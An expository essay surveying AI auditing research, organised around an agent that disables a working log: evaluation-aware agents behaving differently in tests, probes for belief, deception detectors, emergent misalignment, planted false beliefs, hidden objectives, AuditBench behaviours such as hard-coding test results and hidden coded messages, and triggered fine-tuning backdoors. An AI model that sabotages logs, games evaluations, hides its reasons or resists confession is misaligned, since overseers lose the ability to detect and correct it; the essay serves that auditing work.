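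If the agent can't recognise tests, the result is the ordinary problem that no finite set of observations proves a general rule. Testers can still estimate how often the agent fails if they can draw tasks at random from those it will face. If it handled 3,000 such tasks without a failure, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.1%. This inference fails if the agent can recognise a test, because its behaviour in the sample no longer represents its behaviour in use, and more tests of the same recognisable kind don't help. The second premise therefore matters in practice, although the proof doesn't need it.

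A simulation in the paper shows how large the gap can be. Agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge, but in deployment they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another wants to take as few steps as possible and uses the guardrails as a signal to choose the safe path. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, they failed at these rates:

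| | With guardrails, as in the tests | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

A tester who removed the guardrails from a few of the tests would have found the problem at once. But this requires guessing which signal the agent uses, and a language model could use anything from the wording of a prompt to the type of task. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to switch policies when it saw an explicit sign that it was being evaluated. This shows that developers can easily train such behaviour on purpose, but not that ordinary training produces it.

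Santos-Grueiro's second result shows that an agent's behaviour can't differ much between tests and deployment if the agent can barely tell them apart, so testers can aim to make the two hard to distinguish. Let I be the *mutual information* between the agent's observations and the setting it is in, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. The probability of any action can then differ between the settings by at most √(2I), with I in natural units. Suppose the agent's observations let it guess the setting correctly 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Then I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points, so an agent that never disabled a working log in tests would do so in at most 10% of deployment cases. At 75% accuracy, the limit is about 51 points, which is too loose to be reassuring.

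The bound applies to everything the agent observes, including the task itself, so a realistic simulator is not enough to make a test for sabotage look like everyday work. The bound also limits only average rates, so a 10-point limit would allow an agent to cause a disaster every time it met a situation that makes up 1% of its work.

Santos-Grueiro's argument limits what an auditor can infer when an agent passes a behavioural test, but such tests can still reveal failures. The argument concerns which agents are possible, not how often training produces them, so it doesn't show that an agent that passes is likely to be misaligned.

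### When the diagnosis can wait

An auditor can predict an agent's choice without knowing the cause if every explanation that still fits the evidence leads to the same choice. The misinformed agent and the reweighted agent choose alike even for a new command, as long as the command's results depend only on whether the process is faulty.

An operator can still make the same prediction about agents that are not equivalent in this way. A third agent in Santos-Grueiro's grid wants to avoid the lava but needs the guardrails to find its way. Its goal differs from that of the agent that takes shortcuts, yet an operator can predict that both are dangerous on a bridge without guardrails and keep them off it.

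The company needs the diagnosis to repair the agent, because correcting its beliefs would stop the misinformed agent but not the reweighted one. The company can withdraw the agent's permission to disable logs based on a forecast alone, but before restoring that permission, it needs to know whether the repair addressed the right fault.

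## What a model's statements and internal states add

An auditor who questions the misinformed agent and the reweighted agent, or inspects their activations, assumes that the agents differ in some way that their choices about the logging process don't show. Philosophers disagree about whether such a difference must exist. If two descriptions fit every choice an agent could make, perhaps only one is true, or perhaps both describe the same facts in different ways.

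### Whether there is a fact to find

The philosopher Edward Elliott compares these positions in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. *Constructivists* treat probabilities and utilities as a summary of an agent's preferences. *Realists* hold that an agent's degrees of belief exist independently of its preferences and help to cause them. Only on the realist view can two agents with all the same preferences still differ.

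Realists still have to say which differences between descriptions matter. Multiplying all of an agent's probabilities by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged. So does replacing each probability p with 10ᵖ, as long as the formula that combines probabilities with utilities changes to match. Elliott regards both as changes of notation, like measuring length in inches instead of metres. In a change of notation, a fixed rule converts each old number into a new one, and beliefs and values can still vary independently.

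The rewriting that turns the misinformed agent into the reweighted agent fails this test. Suppose the misinformed agent values an hour of computing time at 10 whether or not the process is faulty. After the rewriting, that hour is worth 40 if the process is faulty and 2.5 if it is working, and no fixed rule can turn 10 into both values. On Elliott's view, the two agents therefore have different psychologies. An auditor can't determine from this which description is true of a particular agent.

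Perhaps neither is true of some language models. To choose among acts on the two states, a network needs only the figures that combine probability and value, +8 for the possible gain and −4 for the possible loss. Training might produce a network that computes these directly and never represents probability and value separately. An agent is unlikely to work this way if it responds sensibly when an auditor tells it to assume a particular chance of a fault, because it has to replace the probability while keeping its values.

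The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* does not require separate internal parts. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt a version in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. They accept that several attributions may predict equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which is right. For example, someone who believes they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

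An auditor who takes the intentional stance can still distinguish the logging agents, because the stance covers everything they would do, including in a sandbox with a stipulated 20% chance of a fault. If two descriptions of an agent make the same predictions for every test, this auditor could stop, while a realist would have reason to keep examining the agent's internals. This difference matters less for repairs than it might seem, because if correcting an agent's information would change its behaviour under one description but not the other, the descriptions already make different predictions.

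### Statements and sincerity

A stated probability helps separate an agent's beliefs from its values only if the agent is sincere. But stating a probability is also an act, and the agent's values affect whether it is sincere.

Suppose the auditor will correct the agent's information if it answers 0.8 and retrain its values if it answers 0.2. The misinformed agent answers 0.8 because it believes it. The reweighted agent believes 0.2, but retraining would make it leave more faulty processes running, which it considers a serious loss, so it will also answer 0.8 unless it cares enough about honesty. To rely on the answer, the auditor doesn't need to know all the agent's values, but must still assume that one of them, honesty, was left intact by whatever corrupted the agent's attitude to logs.

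A sincere agent may also lack access to the relevant information. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes between the information a model contains, the information it uses to reach conclusions, and the information available to it when it assesses itself. In one experiment that Agolli cites, a classifier applied to a model's activations distinguished the model's correct answers from its errors with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74.

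Self-reports can still be informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful much more broadly. Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training them on correct answers or secure code. None of the training examples asked the models to assess themselves.

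The researchers compared three measures:

- **Harmfulness.** Each model answered 320 provocative prompts ten times, and another model rated the worst of the ten answers.
- **Intentions.** The models chose between harmless and harmful options in hypothetical situations.
- **Self-assessment.** The models rated themselves in four ways, one of which was to answer an unrelated question in one language if they were harmless and another if they were harmful.

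The table gives averages across the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, including the originals, the rank correlation was 0.90 between harmfulness and intentions, 0.89 between intentions and self-assessment, and 0.79 between harmfulness and self-assessment. These correlations are high, but an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would misjudge some of the repaired models. Models retrained on correct trivia answers were slightly more harmful than those trained only on insecure code, yet rated themselves much less harmful. This mismatch came from the two smaller model sizes,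 whose self-ratings recovered more than their behaviour did.

If the answers were sincere, they suggest corrupted values. A model that gave dangerous advice because it thought the advice was safe would presumably call itself harmless. The trivia models usually chose the harmful option even when the question explicitly described the harm.

Vaugrante and colleagues are cautious about calling this introspection. Training may have given the models a harmful character that came with a description of itself. If so, they could describe themselves accurately without examining themselves. The models also had no reason to conceal their harmfulness, whereas an agent trying to avoid retraining would.

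### Looking for belief in the activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations does not have to rely on the model's statements. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend examining internal states because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on language models. Experimenters can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money, and the money may not motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behaviour too limited to interpret, though this is less of a problem with agents that carry out long tasks.

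The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train separately from the model. They run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record its activations as a list of numbers, x. The probe then learns a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. An auditor could feed in "the logging process is faulty" and see whether the score resembles those of statements the model treats as true.

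A probe might instead detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It stays the same when a statement is reworded, and fits together across statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".
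- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why a probe's accuracy alone is not enough. One team's probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but the test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

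To test whether a model uses the internal state that a probe reads, researchers can alter the activations so that the probe classifies a true statement as false, then check whether the model's answers get worse. What counts as worse depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model uses accurate beliefs to inform people and a dishonest one uses them to deceive, so the same change in belief can have opposite effects on what they write. An auditor therefore needs some idea of the model's goals to show that an internal state works as a belief.

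### What changes when a model plays Darwin

A language model that plays Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes to test whether the model also starts to represent such claims as true.

They gave Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B 15 personas: ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They induced the personas with prompts, biographical facts, or training on 300 answers in character. They also used a more thorough method, Open Character Training, which trains a model on a character's outlook and its descriptions of itself. For comparison, they made emergently misaligned models.

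The probes learned from 800 true and 800 false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues set the average score of false statements at 0 and that of true ones at 1, then measured how far each kind of training moved the relevant falsehoods. They also made the models assert false claims, challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checked whether they used the claims in later reasoning. The results for Llama were:

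| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training a model to answer in character changed what it said much more than what it represented as true. The model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged. It defended truths that the character would have known 64.9% of the time, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. Emergent misalignment had a larger effect on what the model represented as true, which suggests that training can corrupt a model's values and beliefs together.

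The two results are not quite comparable, because the persona figures concern outdated beliefs, while the shift of 0.28 concerns statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. Scores for neutral statements hardly changed. An endorsement is partly a value judgement, so a higher score for it may reflect approval rather than a changed belief about the facts. The denials are a better test of belief, and their scores also moved towards "true".

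The probe scores also seem to reflect plausibility. After Llama was trained on answers in character, its average score for the characters' false beliefs was 0.43. Training had raised it by only 0.05, from about 0.38, which was already well above the average for false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may measure coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Still, a statement's score helped to predict behaviour. The persona-trained model defended about 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above average and 7% of those one standard deviation below.

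A long conversation can change these representations much more than a persona does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3's activations as it processed "yes" or "no" answers to factual questions. When a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples, the probe began to score wrong answers as factual. The researchers then trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it would pick out the true answer in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

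Even this probe failed when the researchers replayed two other conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the probe scored wrong answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than right ones. Its scores for answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

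The two studies used different models and different kinds of claim, and "Do you experience qualia?" has a less settled answer than a question about the aether. Still, Lampinen and colleagues' result should make auditors cautious about probing a coding agent at the end of a long session. If the agent's representation of the logging process had flipped, checking the probe against general facts would not reveal it. The auditor would need to check the probe against known facts about that machine, at the point in the session where the agent acted.

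### Telling a believed falsehood from a performed one

The word "believe" is hard to apply to a model that may be playing a role. Smith and colleagues describe an honesty test in which a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again.

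A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini abandon that claim, and think the prompt changed what it believed about its identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just following instructions. So a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be lying, playing a part or reporting a belief that the new prompt gave it.

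An auditor can tell the agent to drop any pretence, challenge its claim, or check whether it still relies on the claim when doing so would defeat one of its other aims. None of these tests is conclusive, because a liar can keep lying when questioned, and an obedient model may treat "stop role-playing" as an instruction to play someone else. An agent that is only pretending can also do real harm. If it plays a saboteur while connected to a real machine, it can delete a real log, whatever it believes.

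### Why deception is hard to label

Many researchers hope to build a *deception detector*, perhaps using a probe, that would show when a model is trying to mislead someone. To test one, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most, *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

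Suppose the logging agent disables a working process and then reports that the process was faulty. The report was an honest mistake if the agent believed it, but deceptive if the agent believed the process was working and wanted to hide what it had done. To label the example, a researcher has to know what the agent believed and wanted, which is what the auditor hoped the detector would help to reveal.

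Smith and colleagues describe a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps to infer the third. Researchers who study animals can assume drives such as hunger and fear, and use them to infer beliefs from actions. With language models, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so researchers have to attribute them together, and more than one combination may fit the model's actions.

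Some misleading behaviour involves no such plan. A stick insect misleads predators just by its appearance, and a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may only have learned that whining works. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsh wording. Varying what the model is told about the monitor could help to distinguish these, because the wording should change with that information only if it is part of a plan.

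A deliberate falsehood may not be an attempt to deceive. When a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help to build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter, Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so on purpose. The wrong answer seems to have been a way to refuse while still following the format instruction. A researcher who recorded only the letter would have labelled the answer deceptive.

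Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each of them useful but incomplete.

| Approach | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of intent to deceive | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | This misses deception that the model does not write down |
| Train a known false belief into a model | Researchers still have to check that the model believes it |
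| Study deception in realistic tasks | There are more possible explanations for what the model does |
| Train on simple deception and hope the detector generalises | Testing this requires labelled examples of strategic deception |

Realistic tasks seem the most promising for auditing coding agents because they show what an agent does as well as what it says. When a model contradicts itself in a chat, it is unclear which statement expresses its belief. But if an agent says that a process is faulty and then uses the process's output to debug something else, that is evidence that it doesn't believe what it said.

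### When a state counts as a belief

On Agolli's more exact account, an agent believes a claim if it uses the claim as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and lets it guide what it does. Someone testing a working hypothesis also draws conclusions from it, but only conditionally, to decide what to check next. By this standard, a coding agent that writes "the process is faulty" has not shown that it believes this. Planning later repairs around the fault without checking for it again would be stronger evidence.

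Agolli discusses *epistemic akrasia*, believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. For example, an agent might conclude from sound reasoning that some software has a security flaw, then receive a credible but mistaken warning that its reasoning is probably defective. It might accept the warning but keep the conclusion. From outside, the agent could look simply inconsistent.

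Agolli proposes two experiments to show that the agent really holds two attitudes. In the first, researchers change the internal signal that governs whether the agent keeps its conclusion, but not the warning. In the second, they change how reliable the warning's source appears, but not the signal. If the first change affects only whether the agent keeps its conclusion, and the second affects only what it judges to be justified, the two attitudes have separate grounds.

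The logging case raises a similar question if an agent says its evidence points to a working process and then disables it. The agent may believe what it says but care too little about the log, like the reweighted agent. Or its values could be fine, and it may still believe the process is faulty despite its own assessment. Agolli's experiments could help distinguish these explanations if researchers can find a signal that represents confidence in the fault and not just a tendency to disable the process.

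An agent's self-assessments can be accurate overall but more often wrong than right when they conflict with its actions. In an example Agolli constructed, an agent receives warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, and its self-assessment correctly judges whether the reasoning was sound in 920 cases. The process that decides which conclusions to keep uses different information. In 101 cases, the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and in 57 of those the self-assessment is wrong. An auditor is most likely to investigate cases like these, and high overall accuracy is not enough reason to trust the agent's statements about them. Agolli chose these figures to show what is possible, and no study has yet shown that a current model is divided in this way.

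### One model, several sets of beliefs

Diagnosing a corrupted belief or value assumes that an agent has one set of beliefs and one set of values. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. The Queen dislikes having bards at court, while Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy the game. An observer who took the Queen's speeches as Roberta's own would misjudge what Roberta believes and wants.

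Sturgeon and colleagues' persona results fit the idea that a model resembles Roberta, with stable beliefs behind the characters it plays. The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed fit it less well. In one, two models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma's representation of the right answers swung back and forth, seeming to follow whichever side was speaking. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite evidence that models represent truth in different directions for closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negative claims about cities. They think this counts weakly against a single representation of belief.

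If beliefs and values vary with context, an auditor has to diagnose a particular set-up, including the model, its instructions and the session so far. The same model could be misinformed about the logging process under one prompt and care too little about the log under another. A company that corrected the agent's information and saw it behave well would have tested the repair only under the prompt it used.

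## Poisoned facts and poisoned goals

Someone may have corrupted an agent's beliefs or values deliberately. *Poisoning* means altering the data that a model learns from or reads so that the model later misbehaves. An attacker who wants the logging agent to destroy records could convince it that the process is usually faulty, producing the misinformed agent. Or the attacker could make it care more about clearing faults and less about keeping records, producing the reweighted agent. Since these two agents make the same choices about the process, an investigator who sees only those choices can't tell which method the attacker used.

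A cruder attack that trained the agent to dislike logs would be easier to diagnose. The agent would then resemble the log-averse agent, which disables a process even when it is sure the process works.

### Three places to attack

An attacker can interfere with a model in three places:

- **What it learns as fact.** The training data contain documents that state a falsehood, such as that a certain logging process usually fails.
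- **What training rewards.** The training process favours answers that the developers would not want, such as ones that clear faults at any cost.
- **What it reads while working.** A web page, a status report or the agent's own stored notes contain a falsehood. The model's weights stay the same, and the first effect is on its beliefs.

Knowing where an attack was made doesn't establish what it changed inside the model. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) but didn't demonstrate it. Some documents made the model reward hack more, and others made it do so less. Material that looked like information had changed the model's behaviour. Training that penalises behaviour could also change beliefs. For example, an agent penalised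 whenever it leaves a process running might learn that faults are common.

How far a change spreads is one clue to whether an agent's beliefs or its values were corrupted. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared training on politically slanted conversations with training on synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming. The conversations affected what the models did in a later task, while the documents changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly but not their behaviour on later tasks. This is weak evidence about any particular model because the two kinds of training also covered different subjects. Other researchers have planted facts that did affect later tasks.

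The third place is the easiest to check. An investigator can rerun the task without the suspect document, or with the agent's notes cleared, and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, something the agent read caused the behaviour. That text may have given the agent instructions rather than a false belief.

### How deep a planted belief goes

Researchers plant false beliefs on purpose, partly to build models on which they can test auditing methods. The usual technique is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a falsehood as true, and the researchers train a second model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured whether such a model believes the falsehood or only repeats it. They used three tests:

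- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in related tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write code for a smart oven accordingly, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** It keeps the claim when told that its training included something false, when asked to find errors in a text that states the claim, and when another model argues against it for four turns.
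- **Internal representation.** Its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They compared training the model on documents with giving it a persuasive prompt and with editing its weights directly. Editing did badly on most tests. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents mostly defended it, and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them.

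How well a belief took hold depended on how plausible it was. The last column comes from a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers searched the model's activations for any single direction that separated planted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Behaviour after document training | Distinguishable from truths inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Robust | No |
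| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly robust | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly robust | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues point out that even a clear internal difference doesn't prove disbelief, because it may reflect a quirk of the synthetic documents. A false failure rate for one company's logging process would probably belong near the top of the table, because little else the model had learned would contradict it. An auditor should therefore expect the falsehoods most useful to an attacker to be among the hardest to detect.

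Some of these tests can't distinguish belief from pretence. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* applied four measures from earlier work on planted beliefs to a model that had only been told to pretend to believe a claim. The model scored 100% on all four, and kept nearly all of its score when a prompt warned that its training had included something false. The post proposes checking whether a model acts on the claim when doing so conflicts with another of its goals, such as avoiding harm. In a trial with a dangerous falsehood about bleach, no version of the model scored above 20%, and the one told to pretend scored highest. One commenter suspected that the synthetic documents were inconsistent, so the trial may show only that the model never came to believe the falsehood.

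*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when an agent reads a falsehood at run time. In one comparison, 30% of answers from the small model Qwen3-8B followed a false fact in the prompt, but only 8% did so without naming the prompt as the source. The model's activations also contained signs that it represented such facts as false. Both findings could help an investigator, though a false report about one machine might leave no such sign, because the model has nothing to check the report against.

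Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact this way rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of falsity also largely disappeared. Under repeated challenge, however, the model held on to a tagged fact less well than a model trained on documents about that fact.

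The researchers also rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag, even in its chain of thought. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that it may only have taught the model to hide where the fact came from. An investigator has the same problem with any model that was penalised during training for revealing its reasons.

### A false belief that serves a hidden goal

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game*, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. The flaw combined a false belief with a corrupted goal. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. The first team used synthetic documents to teach a version of Llama 3.3 70B that reward models have 52 biases, all of them fictional. The team also trained Llama to exploit such biases and to deny doing so.

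The model's behaviour depends on both a false belief and a goal. For example, it may keep recommending bottled water, one of the habits an auditor later found, because it believes reward models favour bottled water and it wants a high score. It would have no reason to recommend the water if it held that belief but didn't care about its score, and it wouldn't know to do so if it wanted a high score but had never heard of the bias. An auditor who saw only the recommendations might instead conclude that the model wrongly thinks tap water is unsafe.

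Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. According to Shah and colleagues, these teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. Questioning the model helped little because its makers had trained it not to confess, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds that nobody could recognise the fictional biases from the answers alone. Confessions would have been poor evidence anyway, since ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 4 of the 22 audit questions in *Did you lie?* (2026).

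In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its activations. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on searching the training data and examining activations. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

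In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found signs of more than a third of the 52 biases without asking the model about any of them. They ran the altered model and the original on the same ordinary text and compared the scores each gave to every possible next word. Words whose scores rose most often pointed to subjects that the training had covered. The method needs only those scores, so an auditor can use it without access to the weights. But a raised score for "water" is consistent with a false belief about water, a liking for it, or a plan to please a reward model. An auditor who identifies a subject this way still has to work out what the model learned about it.

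### Which hidden behaviours could be false beliefs?

The auditing game used a single model, whereas *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For every behaviour, the researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They trained two versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 documents describing made-up evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained each version not to confess, using a milder method for one of each pair and a stronger one for the other.

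An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |
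| Chat, and changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three helpers worked best on models trained on documents. Across all the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models but, on average, made the investigator slightly worse on those with the stronger training.

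Useful evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right answer. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool detected activity in the model related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The "honest" versions of models also often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

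The benchmark scores whether a guess captures the behaviour, so it doesn't test whether an investigator can separate beliefs from values. Several of the 14 behaviours could come from a false belief in an agent with good values. The table lists five of these, each with an observation that would count against the false belief.

| Hidden behaviour | False belief that could explain it | Evidence against that explanation |
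|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | Users are very likely to harm animals | It still withholds the information when it accepts that harm is very unlikely |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | Users usually know better | It agrees straight after working out the correct answer |
| Invents citations about AI safety | The papers exist | It keeps citing them after a search finds nothing |
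| Criticises laws that regulate AI | Such laws do not work | It criticises a law that it accepts would work |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | Their work has no flaws | It finds flaws in the same text when someone else submits it |

The animal case is the closest to the logging agent. A model that overestimates the chance of harm and a model that gives harm too much weight would both refuse too often, and stipulating the probability in the sandbox was a way to separate such agents. Other behaviours are much harder to explain as the result of a false belief. One model hides coded messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is producing training data for other models. That belief may be accurate, and even if it were mistaken, it wouldn't explain why the model hides the messages.

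The 28 models trained on documents raise a further difficulty, because they learned their behaviour as a fact about themselves. The documents described PRISM-4 as flattering its users, for example, and a model told that it was PRISM-4 then flattered them. The evaluations in the documents never took place, but training made their conclusion true. An auditor could test such a model by telling it that the documents were fabricated and that PRISM-4 has no such habit. If the flattery stopped, it had depended on the model's belief about its own character. If it continued, the training had probably given the model a habit or a value that no longer depended on that belief.

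### What training data and weights reveal

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a practical reason to look for poisoning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each 20 times. The attacks used examples that passed ordinary content filters, and some models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger or code.

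At a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models, the auditor caught 1.4% of attacks when it could only question the models, 23.1% when it could only read the dataset, and 56.2% with all its tools. Reading the dataset helped because it gave the auditor ideas for questions, such as whether an odd phrase was a trigger. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit, which makes the detection rates unstable. With one combination of four tools, the auditor caught 4.2% of attacks, and adding the ability to run code raised this to 56.2%.

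An auditor without the dataset may still be able to work out its subject from the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first five words or word fragments. They translated that difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate the effects of the training. With the difference added, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

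Across 33 altered models, 20 of them with planted false facts, an AI investigator with these clues and five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An investigator with 50 questions and no clues did so in 39%. The traces come from training on a single narrow subject, and they fade when the data also include unrelated text. When half the data was unrelated, investigators could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Kocher and colleagues' comparison of word scores is less affected by unrelated text, and still found relevant words when there was twice as much unrelated text as text on the subject.

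With both methods, it is easier to find out what the training was about than what it taught. False documents about failing logs and rewards for clearing faults could each leave traces related to logs and faults. To tell them apart, an auditor would want to see the training examples, which show whether someone asserted a falsehood or rewarded a bad choice.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a behaviour back to such examples. The open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests after *preference training*, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour one over the other. Nobody had deliberately poisoned the data. The researchers measured how the model's activations for its new, compliant answers differed from those for its earlier refusals. They then looked for training pairs in which the favoured answer differed from the rejected one in the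 same way. The top-ranked pairs favoured complying with an offensive request over refusing it.

This is good evidence that training rewarded compliance. It is weaker evidence of what the model learned, because the same pairs could have taught it that such requests are harmless or that its developers did not object to them.

### Repairing the right fault

In the pure cases, a repair aimed at the wrong fault has no effect. The table shows the expected value each agent assigns to disabling the process after each repair.

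| Repair | Misinformed agent | Reweighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Convince it that the chance of a fault is 0.2 | −14, leaves it alone | +4, still disables it |
| Restore the developers' values | +4, still disables it | −14, leaves it alone |

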